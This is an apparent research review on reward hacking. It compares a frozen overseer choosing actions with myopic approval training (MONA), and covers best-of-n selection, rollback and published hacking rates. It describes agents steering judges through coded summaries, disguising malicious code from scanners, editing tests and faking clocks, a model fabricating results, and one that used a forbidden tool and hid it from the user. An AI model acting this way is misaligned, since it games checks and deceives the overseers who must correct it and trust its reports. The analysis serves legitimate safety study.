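Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. As approval depends more on the actual outcome, they expect observed reward to rise, possibly through hacks, and safety to fall.

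1. The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself, and approves of a click if the click would help it do so. This leaves little room for hacking, but the agent can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't complete.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. The agent can learn plans that the overseer could recognise but not carry out. It still gets credit only for steps whose value the overseer can see.
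3. The overseer consults a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a team of researchers. The agent can then learn plans that the overseer wouldn't understand, which may improve its performance. But traders earn money by forecasting the reward, whether or not they like how the agent gets it. In the lending task, they might notice nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the hack without knowing it.
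4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in the real environment, and the reward it earns becomes the approval. This excludes hacks that the overseer would almost never complete. However, it rewards the agent for nudging the overseer into hacks that it might complete by mistake.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer scores the result. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary RL. With an imperfect one, the agent misses some hacks. If the simulated website has no demonstration mode, for example, the agent can't learn to use it.
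6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer calculates approval from the actual rewards as ordinary RL would. Performance and hacking are then the same as under ordinary RL.

The researchers have not tested this whole range in a realistic setting, so the order rests mostly on argument.

A prediction market is an example of a more general danger that Filan described. An overseer may foresee that clicking on the demonstration mode will produce the word "confirmed" but not that the success is fake, and so approve of the click. An overseer that foresees neither, or both, gives the click low approval. More foresight can therefore make approval less safe before it makes it safer. Lindner agreed, but he thought that overseers would usually be at one of the extremes, and he couldn't think of a convincing example of the middle apart from the market.

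Filan then suggested one, in which the agent might hand the job to something else that pursues goals, such as a company or another program. Suppose the booking agent hires an agency that gets paid for each confirmation. The overseer can correctly predict that the agency will produce a confirmation, even without knowing how. Developers could forbid approval for such actions, but Filan pointed out that they are hard to define, since even asking a friend for help is similar. Lindner replied that an overseer who approves an action because of this prediction is building the outcome reward into the approval, which designers of an approval signal have to avoid. He did not claim to have a general way to avoid it.

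### Steering a frozen model

The lending task shows what can happen when approval comes from finishing the task. In the original version, a language model scored each summary for mentions of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version in which a frozen model read the summary and decided whether to grant the loan, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, so the agent's own later decision did not affect the reward for its summary.

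The agent quickly learned to hack again. It conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality, although nobody had trained that model to look for hints. The researchers detected this dependence by swapping applicants' nationalities.

This happens because the path in the diagram from the agent's action to the approval now runs through the summary and the frozen model's decision, which gives the agent a control incentive on that decision. MONA removes the agent's incentive to cooperate with its future self, but here the frozen model could take the future self's place. The frozen model already tended to accept applicants with favourable summaries, so the agent only had to learn when to write one.

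The ordinary RL agent seems to have begun with the same trick. Early in training, it had only a small lead over a frozen model that decided from the same summaries, which suggests that the summaries steered both almost equally well. The lead then grew to about half of the RL agent's own reward, similar to the MONA agent's lead. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the RL agent moved from exploiting the model's existing habits to using a better code, which it could read more easily than the frozen model could.

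Even then, the frozen model's decisions probably weren't fair. If the agent was earning close to 1 point per decision, the frozen model was earning about 0.5, which is more than the maximum of 0.4 available from cash flow alone.

This matters for direct choice because an overseer often acts on something that another model wrote. Suppose a small model condenses long web pages so that a frozen overseer can choose clicks using less compute. If developers train the small model on whether "confirmed" eventually appears, it can learn which descriptions lead the overseer to click on which elements. The overseer still chooses every action, and nobody has trained it to hack, but it may carry out a hack that the small model has learned. Freezing the overseer could make it easier to steer, since a description that works once will keep working.

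The small model would have no incentive to choose its words for their effect on the clicks if nobody trained it further, or if its reward came only from a judgement of whether each summary was accurate. In the second case, it could still learn to write summaries that merely look accurate.

### Language models as judges

In MONA's programming and lending tasks, the overseers were language models, and they could give similar scores to work of very different quality. For the capitalisation problem in the programming task, each agent's list of ten tests contained only one or two wrong answers. The scoring rule deducts 0.7 points for a wrong answer to a valid input, so each list should have averaged between 0.86 and 0.93. But the MONA agent's tests could catch a program that ignored every word after the first, while the same program could pass as many of the ordinary RL agent's single-word tests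 as a correct program.

The gap was larger in the lending task, where the judge deducted almost nothing although nationality was driving the ordinary RL agent's decisions. The judge had instructions to think step by step before rating, so reasoning alone did not solve the problem. A stronger model might not have done much better with the same information. A summary in which a teacher has very little disposable income is reasonable by itself, and the hack becomes visible only next to the summary of an otherwise identical Welsh teacher. Seeing such pairs would probably have helped the judge more than greater intelligence.

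The MONA experiments don't vary the strength of these judges, so they can't show how much a stronger one would help. In the programming task, a stronger judge would presumably miss fewer wrong answers, but it would still give trivial tests full marks if it followed its instructions exactly. Asking the judge a better question might therefore help more than using a stronger model. For example, a judge asked whether the tests would expose a bad program would penalise ten copies of the same test.

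Training against a judge can also make bad behaviour harder to detect. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious emails, and a scanner that checks its outgoing code. If the scanner's verdict is part of the reward, an agent trained with ordinary RL may learn to disguise the code instead of giving up the emails. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria. They argue that a MONA agent wouldn't learn the disguise, because it doesn't make the action look more useful to the overseer. But if the overseer gives higher approval to emails that seem harmless, an agent could learn to make harmful ones seem harmless within a single step.

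When developers notice such a failure, they usually correct the reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this works only if developers can recognise the bad behaviour, fix it without breaking the agent, and replace the agent before it does serious damage. Direct choice has a practical advantage here, because developers who discover that the overseer trusts the reseller can add a warning to its prompt, which may change its next click. An agent that has already learned to use the reseller needs more training with the corrected scores.

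### Ngo's argument against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training doesn't prevent an agent from manipulating its supervisor over many steps. As Filan summarised the argument, a person who approves of an action has usually imagined what will follow and judged that outcome. If the person misjudges it, the approval rewards a bad long-term plan even though training covers only one step. In Ngo's example, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The person approves of the paragraph because they imagine the finished book selling well, but the book will contain propaganda in favour of AI.

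Lindner agreed that such a plan could be optimal under myopic training, but thought training was unlikely to find it. Each step must get more approval than the alternatives, he argued, and the early steps of a hack usually look odd. If switching on a demonstration mode gets an approval of 0.2 and searching for a table gets 0.6, the agent learns to search, however good the rest of the hack would have been.

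Filan offered a deliberately unrealistic counterexample. An AI system makes chemicals, and one of them makes its overseer slightly woozy and content. The overseer foresees that this chemical will lead to a thumbs up, takes that as a good sign and approves of it now. Training then gradually leads to stronger chemicals, which get more approval at each step. Lindner did not object to the logic but said the question was how often such a path exists. He added that an overseer shown a simulation of itself taking the chemical and then approving would be more suspicious than one that had already taken it. This is an advantage of judging actions in advance, but it protects the overseer only from influences it can foresee.

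Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, raised another objection to Ngo's argument, that a dangerous plan has to be approved many times, in roughly independent judgements. Ngo answered that the judgements are not independent, because the same overseer judges every step by where it seems to lead. If the overseer has a 20% chance of misjudging each of ten steps independently, it misjudges all ten in about one plan in ten million. If a single mistaken belief affects every step, it misjudges all ten in one plan in five. A language model would repeat its mistaken beliefs consistently, so one in five is probably closer for errors like trusting the reseller.

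A researcher who later worked on MONA defended myopic training on different grounds. He agreed with Ngo that it doesn't necessarily produce agents that think only one step ahead. But he argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, while a small error in approval is unlikely to, because the overseer wouldn't approve of the steps. Ngo replied that an overseer must consider consequences for its approval to be useful. If it approves of whatever it expects to lead to more berries, the agent learns to seek resources and influence to get them, much as it would if berries were the reward.

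Ngo also thought myopic training would make agents less competitive. Suppose an agent emails a restaurant to ask for a table. Under ordinary RL, the overseer can give the email no reward and reward the agent later, when a good reply arrives. Under myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email immediately. It could wait for the reply before judging, but then the agent would again have an incentive to influence what happens before the judgment. An overseer that writes the email itself also has to guess how the restaurant will respond, but no training process searches for emails that make its guess too optimistic.

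Much of this disagreement depends on whether the overseer is more capable than the agent. The researcher who later worked on MONA expected that it would be, since several AI systems could help a person to judge. He conceded that if the agent were more capable, myopic training might have little or no advantage over ordinary RL in producing the right behaviour. But a more capable overseer could also do the task itself, and he would train an agent anyway because the overseer would be slow and the agent fast. This defence of approval training is therefore strongest when the overseer is more capable, and in that case the main benefit over letting the overseer choose actions is speed.

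### Turner's argument against optimising for an evaluator

Turner objects more generally to agents whose goal is to get high evaluations. He imagines an AI system meant to make diamonds. One part proposes plans, and another part, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the proposing part's only goal is to get high grades, a plan that fools the grader serves that goal as well as a plan that produces diamonds. The proposing part then works against the rest of the system, because it searches for the same errors that the designers are trying to remove.

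The number of possible plans makes this worse. With 50 possible clicks at each of 20 steps, there are about $10^{34}$ plans. A grader that badly overrated only one plan in $10^{24}$ would still badly overrate about ten billion of them, and a thorough enough search for high grades would find one.

Turner would prefer an agent that values diamonds directly. Its ideas about diamonds might be mistaken, but it would want to avoid being misled by them. It would also have little reason to study how the grader works, whereas an agent that had learned to seek high grades might do so. Turner also thinks that an agent's values can be imperfect without disaster, while a single badly overrated plan can ruin a system that searches for the highest grade.

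The same future MONA researcher replied that giving an agent the right values is just as difficult. Developers might mistakenly reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, and the agent might then value pictures and pursue them just as hard. He also argued that a grader only has to be good enough that the particular agent can't find its errors. That standard is more realistic than perfection, but training on approval makes it harder to meet, because the agent improves while the overseer stays frozen.

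Turner's argument concerns what an agent wants, but it doesn't establish that training on approval makes an agent want approval, and he expects that such training often won't. A booking agent could learn to value getting people a table while picking up a bad habit of trusting resellers. Another could learn to do whatever would score well. The two might behave identically throughout training, but on an unfamiliar website only the second would have a reason to look for new ways to impress the overseer. Developers could compare them on tasks where the agent has clear evidence, hidden from the overseer, that the most impressive-looking action won't get anyone a table.

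## What happens when the overseer selects among proposals or can undo actions

A frozen overseer that writes a single action without revisiting it does not search for actions it would wrongly approve, but it is limited to its first idea. Developers can improve it without training by having it choose among several proposed actions or by letting it undo an action after seeing its effects. Both changes give the overseer more chances to find a good action, but also more chances to find one that only looks good.

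### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-$n$ selection, a model independently proposes $n$ actions at each step, and the overseer takes the one it scores highest. The proposing model may be the overseer itself.

The usual measure of how far selection changes behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi$ gives the proposing model's probabilities and $\pi^{(n)}$ the probabilities after selection, the divergence is

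$$D=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^{(n)}}\left[\ln\frac{\pi^{(n)}(a)}{\pi(a)}\right]$$

It is zero if selection changes nothing, and its unit is the nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that

$$D\le\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula comes from ranking the proposals. Let $u$ be the share of the model's proposals that score below a given action. For a single random proposal, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ proposals falls below $u$ only if all of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. If the model almost never writes the same action twice, then

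$$D\approx\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The bound is about 0.64 nats for 4 proposals, 1.84 for 16 and 4.55 for 256. The sixteenfold increase from 16 to 256 proposals adds less than 3 nats to the bound.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which earlier papers treated as exact, can give far too high a divergence when proposals repeat. If there are only two possible actions and the model proposes each half the time, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many proposals the overseer sees. Proposed clicks on a web page often repeat, because most of them go to a few sensible links. Proposed emails and programs rarely repeat, so the formula is close for them.

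Selecting from $n$ proposals also cannot make any action more than $n$ times as likely as it was. Suppose a model uses an unreliable reseller once in 10,000 bookings. Choosing from 16 proposals could raise this to at most 16 in 10,000, whereas long training on the same mistaken scores could raise it to nearly every booking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that selection returns only what the model proposed, so whether it finds a rare exploit depends on how often the model proposes the exploit and how many proposals it makes.

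These limits apply to a single choice. If an overseer selects from 16 proposals at each of twenty steps, the resulting behavior can diverge from the proposing model by up to about 37 nats over the whole task. If the overseer chose the best of 16 complete attempts, the divergence could be at most 1.84 nats.

### One hack in a hundred proposals

Suppose each proposal independently has a 1% chance of being a hack, and the overseer always chooses a hack if there is one. With $n$ proposals, the overseer chooses a hack with probability $1-0.99^n$, the chance that at least one proposal is a hack. For 16 proposals, this is 14.9%.

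If the overseer instead always rejects hacks when a clean proposal exists, it picks a hack only when all 16 proposals are hacks, which has a probability of $10^{-32}$. The proposals are the same in both cases, so the difference in results comes from how the overseer ranks hacks.

Suppose that the true quality of clean proposals is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that a hack has a true quality of 0, and that the overseer ranks clean proposals correctly. If the overseer prefers hacks, the average true quality of the chosen proposal is the chance that none of the $n$ proposals is a hack times the average quality of the best of $n$ clean proposals, or $0.99^n\times n/(n+1)$.

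| Proposals per choice | Bound on divergence (nats) | Hacking rate | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.9% | 0.77 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 14.9% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47.4% | 0.52 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92.4% | 0.08 |

An overseer that always rejected hacks would reach more than 0.99 with 256 proposals.

True quality and the hacking rate both rise until about ten proposals, where quality peaks and the hacking rate is 9.6%. A developer who chose $n$ by true quality alone would end up with almost ten times as much hacking as the proposing model does by itself, and would see no sign of it in the quality scores.

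Most overseers will probably fall between these extremes. If an overseer catches 90% of hacks and ranks the rest at the top, one proposal in a thousand is a hack that gets past it. With 16 proposals, its hacking rate is 1.6%, which is worse than the 1% rate from accepting the first proposal unread. To break even, it has to catch a larger share of hacks as the number of proposals grows, about 94% with 16 proposals and 99.6% with 256.

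Long tasks make this worse. If 1% of proposals are hacks at each of twenty steps, a model that acts on its first proposal hacks at least once in 18% of tasks. With 16 proposals per step and an overseer that prefers hacks, the share rises to 96%.

### The overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar rise and fall at OpenAI. Because human ratings were expensive, they used a large reward model (a model that scores answers) in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of these imperfect reward models and tracked how the large model scored those answers.

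They optimised the answers both by best-of-$n$ selection and by reinforcement learning. With $d=\sqrt{D}$, the curves that fitted the true score were

$$R_{\text{selection}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha'-\beta'\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ describe how much early optimisation helps, and $\beta$ and $\beta'$ describe how quickly the judge's errors take over. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for instance, selection does best at $d=2$, or about 150 proposals, and the whole gain disappears at $d=4$, or about 24 million. The researchers chose the formula for selection using results for up to 1,000 proposals, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

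Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than selection did for the same improvement, so a given divergence is not comparable between the two methods. At the same score from the imperfect judge, the methods looked fairly similar. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the judge's score and the true score, but it reached a higher true score at its peak. This is mild evidence for training over selection, although the models were from the GPT-3 generation and each task was a single answer.

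Better judges allowed more optimisation. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but exploited the judge about as much as a smaller one did. This is somewhat reassuring for an overseer that receives proposals from a stronger model.

### How far to search

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) later explained the shape of these curves in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They proved that under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Developers who can check the true quality of a sample of actions can therefore find the best $n$ once and keep it.

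They also tested a softer rule, where the overseer picks action $a_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r(a_i)}$, and $r(a_i)$ is the action's score. A small $\lambda$ makes the choice nearly random, while a very large $\lambda$ amounts to picking the top-scoring action. In one experiment, they made true quality fall as the score rose, but only among the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more proposals, soft selection with a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than picking the top-scoring answer.

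Soft selection helped less in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studied robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. With more candidate movements, selection increasingly favoured those whose scores were too high. At 75 candidates, softer selection improved results only modestly, and the best setting depended on the kind of error in the scores.

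Accuracy can fall sharply when a reward model chooses among many answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer each question up to 512 times and a reward model pick one answer. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

The remedy subtracts a penalty for unusual answers from the reward model's score. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its error is larger on unusual answers, and the size of that error sets the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on the school problems was still 81.1% when choosing among 512 answers. On the difficult problems, selecting the most typical answer without using the reward model's score gave the highest accuracy, 22.1%.

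The penalty on unusual actions would make the overseer less likely to fall for a strange hack, but also less likely to pick a clever action that it would not have thought of. The overseer would then lose much of the benefit of hearing proposals from a stronger model, which would be a disadvantage in the comparison with MONA.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the useful amount of search to what the judge knows. If a judge learned from $M$ comparisons, and optimisation may move the policy by at most $K$ nats, the largest possible improvement grows roughly as

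$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more search brings no gain. Since $K$ is about $\log n$ for selection, the useful number of proposals $n$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons $M$. The improvement grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. To double it, a judge that learned from 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true scores, judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers per question. The formula fitted well, though $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well in several cases. The same pattern appeared when they replaced selection with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, so the judge's knowledge may limit both methods in the same way. However, the idealised version only reweighted answers the untrained model had already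 written, whereas real training can produce answers that model would almost never write.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a similar result by another researcher, Zhou. Training a model against a language-model judge had inflated the judge's scores, and best-of-$n$ selection reproduced the inflation in programming and competition mathematics without changing the model. At least in those tasks, training seems mainly to have favored overrated answers that the model could already give. If so, an overseer that considers many proposals could lose much of the protection that choosing actions directly is supposed to provide.

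### Agents that choose among candidate actions

Most of these experiments involve a single answer, but *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied selection to every step of long tasks in a computer terminal. One language model proposes four or eight actions, and another reasons about the list and picks the action it judges most likely to make genuine progress. The terminal executes only that action, and the method doesn't train either model.

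Selection improved success rates by 5–10%. The agents also took fewer steps, tested their work more and repeated failed commands less often. With only two proposals, the results were nearly the same as without selection.

Bhandari and colleagues show that selecting among a model's proposals outperforms the model alone if the selected actions are better on average than the model's own, assuming the model finishes the task after either. The theorem about MONA guarantees the same one-step improvement, but selection needs no training and chooses from a handful of proposals instead of all possible actions.

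Their setup also raises doubts about pairing a strong overseer with a weak proposer. On their own, the proposing models succeed on about 47% and 73% of these tasks, and the selecting models on about 82% and 88%. Even if selection added ten percentage points, the weaker proposer would reach only about 57%. The selecting model already has to read the history and reason at every step, so developers could ask it to write the action instead. Selection makes more sense when the overseer chooses among its own proposals, or among those of a model that is better at the task.

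Every step requires up to eight proposals and a call to the selecting model, which reads them all. A thirty-step task would need up to 240 proposals and 30 selections instead of 30 actions. The researchers consider this more of a thought experiment than a practical method because it needs so many model calls. Selecting among complete attempts needs fewer judgements but more copies of the environment. The best system in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) has two different models make ten full attempts in total before a judge picks one, and running that many attempts is hard on a user's own computer.

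Among published results, *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing direct choice with approval training. It used a frozen model, JEV, which answers questions by choosing an option and giving probabilities. In a text-based household game, JEV completed 42.9% of tasks when it picked each action from a list of all valid ones. When JEV instead scored a small language model's actions during training, the trained model completed 82.9%.

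About three-quarters of training's lead can be attributed to a reward the small model also received for completing the task, since it completed 72.8% of tasks with that reward alone. JEV also scored each action after being given the whole attempt, so its scores were not approval in MONA's sense. On tasks whose steps have a fixed order, the model trained with these scores completed 86.8%, at least 6.9 points more than when JEV was given only the steps up to the action it was scoring.

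JEV failed as an actor in specific situations. For example, when the task was to put a heated mug on a table and JEV was standing at the table with a cold mug, it tended to put the mug down. In situations like this, it gave only 14.6% of its probability to actions that led towards heating the mug. Removing the table from the goal raised the figure to 77.6%. JEV could evidently choose the right actions for heating a mug, but was less likely to do so when the goal also included the easier step of putting it on the table.

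Liu and colleagues tried six models and turned reasoning off for the three general language models. An overseer that could reason before each choice might avoid the mistake, so the results probably understate how well direct choice can do. Reminding the models that some parts of a task may depend on others changed their success rates by only a few percentage points.

The results suggest that seeing what happened after an action can help an overseer more than having more options. JEV gave useful actions an average score of 0.41 when it judged them from the steps so far, and gave the same actions 0.59 when it saw how the attempt continued.

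### Rollback

Rollback gives an overseer some of this hindsight while it is still working, which can greatly reduce the damage from careless mistakes. Suppose an overseer makes a mistake on 5% of clicks, and one uncorrected mistake ruins a twenty-click task. Without rollback, the overseer succeeds about 36% of the time. If it notices and undoes 80% of its mistakes, it succeeds about 81% of the time.

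Real environments are harder to restore. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a search method for web agents and notes that actions on websites are often hard to undo. The agent first tries to return to the earlier page in a separate browser tab, so that a failed attempt doesn't disturb the main one. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) describes a simpler rollback that returns the browser to an earlier address. This is enough if the agent has opened the wrong menu, but it won't withdraw a booking request that a restaurant has already received.

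*BEAP-Agent* (2026) reports how often rollback works for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent tried to backtrack in 35.8% of tasks, and 65.5% of its attempts returned it to a valid state. Backtracking took 2.72 steps on average. In the Chrome browser, more than 80% of attempts succeeded. Rollback is reliable enough to be useful, but an overseer that relied on it to make risky clicks harmless would be wrong about a third of the time.

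Rollback also selects on outcomes, and the measure of those outcomes may be wrong. In MONA's camera-blocking game, for example, the hack earns about twice as many points as the intended solution. An overseer that plays the game several times, restores the board after each attempt and keeps the highest-scoring attempt will keep the hack if any attempt finds it. If 1% of attempts are hacks, 16 attempts give the same 14.9% hacking rate as before.

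The overseer found a multi-step hack by making complete attempts and keeping the one with the highest final score. It did not learn anything in the process, and it may never have intended to block the camera. Choosing between complete attempts credits every move with the attempt's final score, which MONA's training avoids.

The overseer could instead judge attempts by the corrected reward, under which the hack scores lower than the intended solution. A language model could similarly check whether the result is what the user wanted, rather than whether the score went up. But a developer with a reliable check of this kind could also use it to train an agent.

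How far back the overseer can undo moves also matters. If it must decide whether to keep each move before the next one, it sees a box in front of the camera and no points yet, so it has no reason to keep that move unless it already understands and wants the hack. If it can wait until the second box is in the hole, it sees the higher score before deciding. Rollback over $k$ steps can therefore favour any hack that fits within $k$ steps, much as training with a horizon of $k$ steps can.

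Short rollback can expose a hack. An overseer that judges a click only in advance might not expect it to open a page marked as a demonstration. With rollback, the overseer can see the page and go back before submitting anything.

Retrying is most dangerous when the task is impossible. Suppose a restaurant has no tables, so honest attempts never make the browser display "confirmed", but 1% of attempts end on the demonstration page, which always displays it. An overseer that makes up to 50 attempts, stopping when it sees the word, reports a booking about 40% of the time, and all of these bookings are fake. Limiting retries would help. So would recording the failures, since a success after 49 failed attempts deserves more suspicion than a success on the first.

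The nearest evidence comes from programming agents. *SpecBench* (2026) compares their programs' scores on visible tests, which the agents can optimise for, with their scores on held-out tests. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. For Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the gap between the two scores was largest under a search method that keeps the version with the best visible score so far. *SpecBench* suggests that this method can preserve real improvements but can also lock in a program that does well only on the visible tests. Codex got its best held-out score with a different search method, so held-out performance depends on how the search uses the scores as well as on how long it runs.

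### Revising work against a score

An overseer can also improve an action before carrying it out. For example, it might draft an email to the restaurant, criticise the draft, and rewrite it until satisfied. This doesn't require a list of proposals or an environment that can be restored, but each revision still pushes the email towards whatever the overseer scores highly.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 college application essays. One copy of a language model scored each essay and suggested changes, another copy rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. Human readers scored every version using the same criteria.

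GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The readers agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but depth, detail and style stopped improving after one revision or got worse towards the end. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for its later essays were rising too.

The model's scores were clearly higher than the human scores when the copy acting as judge and the copy acting as writer saw the same number of earlier drafts and comments. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the finished essay gave scores close to the human ones. The researchers suspect that a judge and a writer with the same history come to misread the criteria in the same ways.

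GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and essay quality is partly a matter of taste, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The remedy still takes little enough effort to be worth using. An overseer that has revised an email several times can give the first and last drafts, unlabelled, to a copy of itself that has not seen the revision history. If the copy rates the first draft higher, the revisions probably raised the score more than they improved the email.

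## Testing whether the overseer itself reward hacks

A frozen overseer may still reward hack because of habits it learned in its own training. Developers train most capable language models partly by ordinary RL on outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of this training by comparing four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, one model was made by training the other further, including with reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and programming. The further-trained model hacked more often in every pair, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks.

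Some of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to hack, because the models without the extra training sometimes got stuck before reaching a point where they could hack. But an overseer good enough to choose actions would presumably not get stuck that way.

### How often models hack when acting alone

Hacks are easiest to count on tasks that nobody can complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. In one task, a function has to count certain integers, and the altered test requires 3 for an input whose correct answer is 2. The model's instructions are to follow the written description and not to change the tests, so any program that passes must be a hack.

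When one expected value was changed to a wrong one, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks in software repositories, where a task can involve many files, and 2.9% of short programming problems. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing an object that compares as equal to anything, or a function that counts its calls and returns a different answer on the second one.

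The wording of the instructions can matter a great deal. The table gives results for impossible tasks with different prompts. The first four rows come from Zhong and colleagues, and the last four from *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of tests by Anthropic.

| Model | Impossible task | Looser or neutral prompt | Prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short programs, contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
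| o3 | Short programs, contradictory tests | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Repositories, contradictory tests | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Repositories, contradictory tests | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

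A better prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's hacking on short programs but had little effect in repositories. Opus 4.6 hacked more often on computer-use tasks when the prompt told it not to. Developers therefore can't assume that a prompt that works on one kind of task will work on another.

Models also hack when an honest solution exists. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models such as o3 cheated on research engineering tasks, for example by replacing the function that reads the clock in order to fool the scorer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

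METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. R&D World reported that OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card that the model sometimes cheated and fabricated research results.

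The cheating made it hard to tell how capable the model was. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. An overseer's performance could be just as hard to interpret unless researchers decide beforehand how to score its hacks.

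Models also hack outside programming. Five of the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built involve no coding. In one, a model working in sales hasn't met its quota by the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service model has to send every customer a link to rate the conversation, and it hacks if it omits the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. Every frontier model they tested hacked at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 hacked the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 hacked the least.

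Rates in ordinary use can look far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored internally. But this figure covers only some kinds of hacking, and a single task can take many completions. If each completion had a 0.01% chance of containing a hack, a task of 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one.

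### Hacking and approving hacks

Since an overseer can act differently from how it judges, there are four combinations, which predict different results for the two arrangements.

| Overseer as actor | Overseer as judge | Direct choice | Approval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't hack | Scores hacks low | No hacking | Little hacking |
| Doesn't hack | Scores some hacks high | No hacking | Agent may learn those hacks |
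| Hacks | Scores hacks low | Hacking | Agent may become cleaner than the overseer |
| Hacks | Scores some hacks high | Hacking | Agent may hack even more than the overseer |

Suppose an overseer hacks 20% of the time when it acts, and the agent starts as a copy of it. As a judge, the overseer gives the hack an approval score of 0.2 and the honest action 0.7. In the idealised training described earlier, with an update size of 1, the agent's hacking rate falls below 0.2% after ten rounds, while the overseer's stays at 20%. In MONA's camera-blocking game, the agent that unlearned its hack was trained on exact approval rather than approval from a model with the same tendency to hack.

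Some of Claude Opus 5's behaviour suggests that such overseers could exist. In one case Anthropic describes, a near-final version of the model was not allowed to fetch web pages with the command-line tool curl. In its reasoning, the model called the rule unambiguous, then argued that it couldn't really apply. It used curl and didn't tell the user. When Anthropic used an experimental method to translate the model's internal activity into words, the output included "deceptive" and "dishonest", along with speculation about how a grader would see the action.

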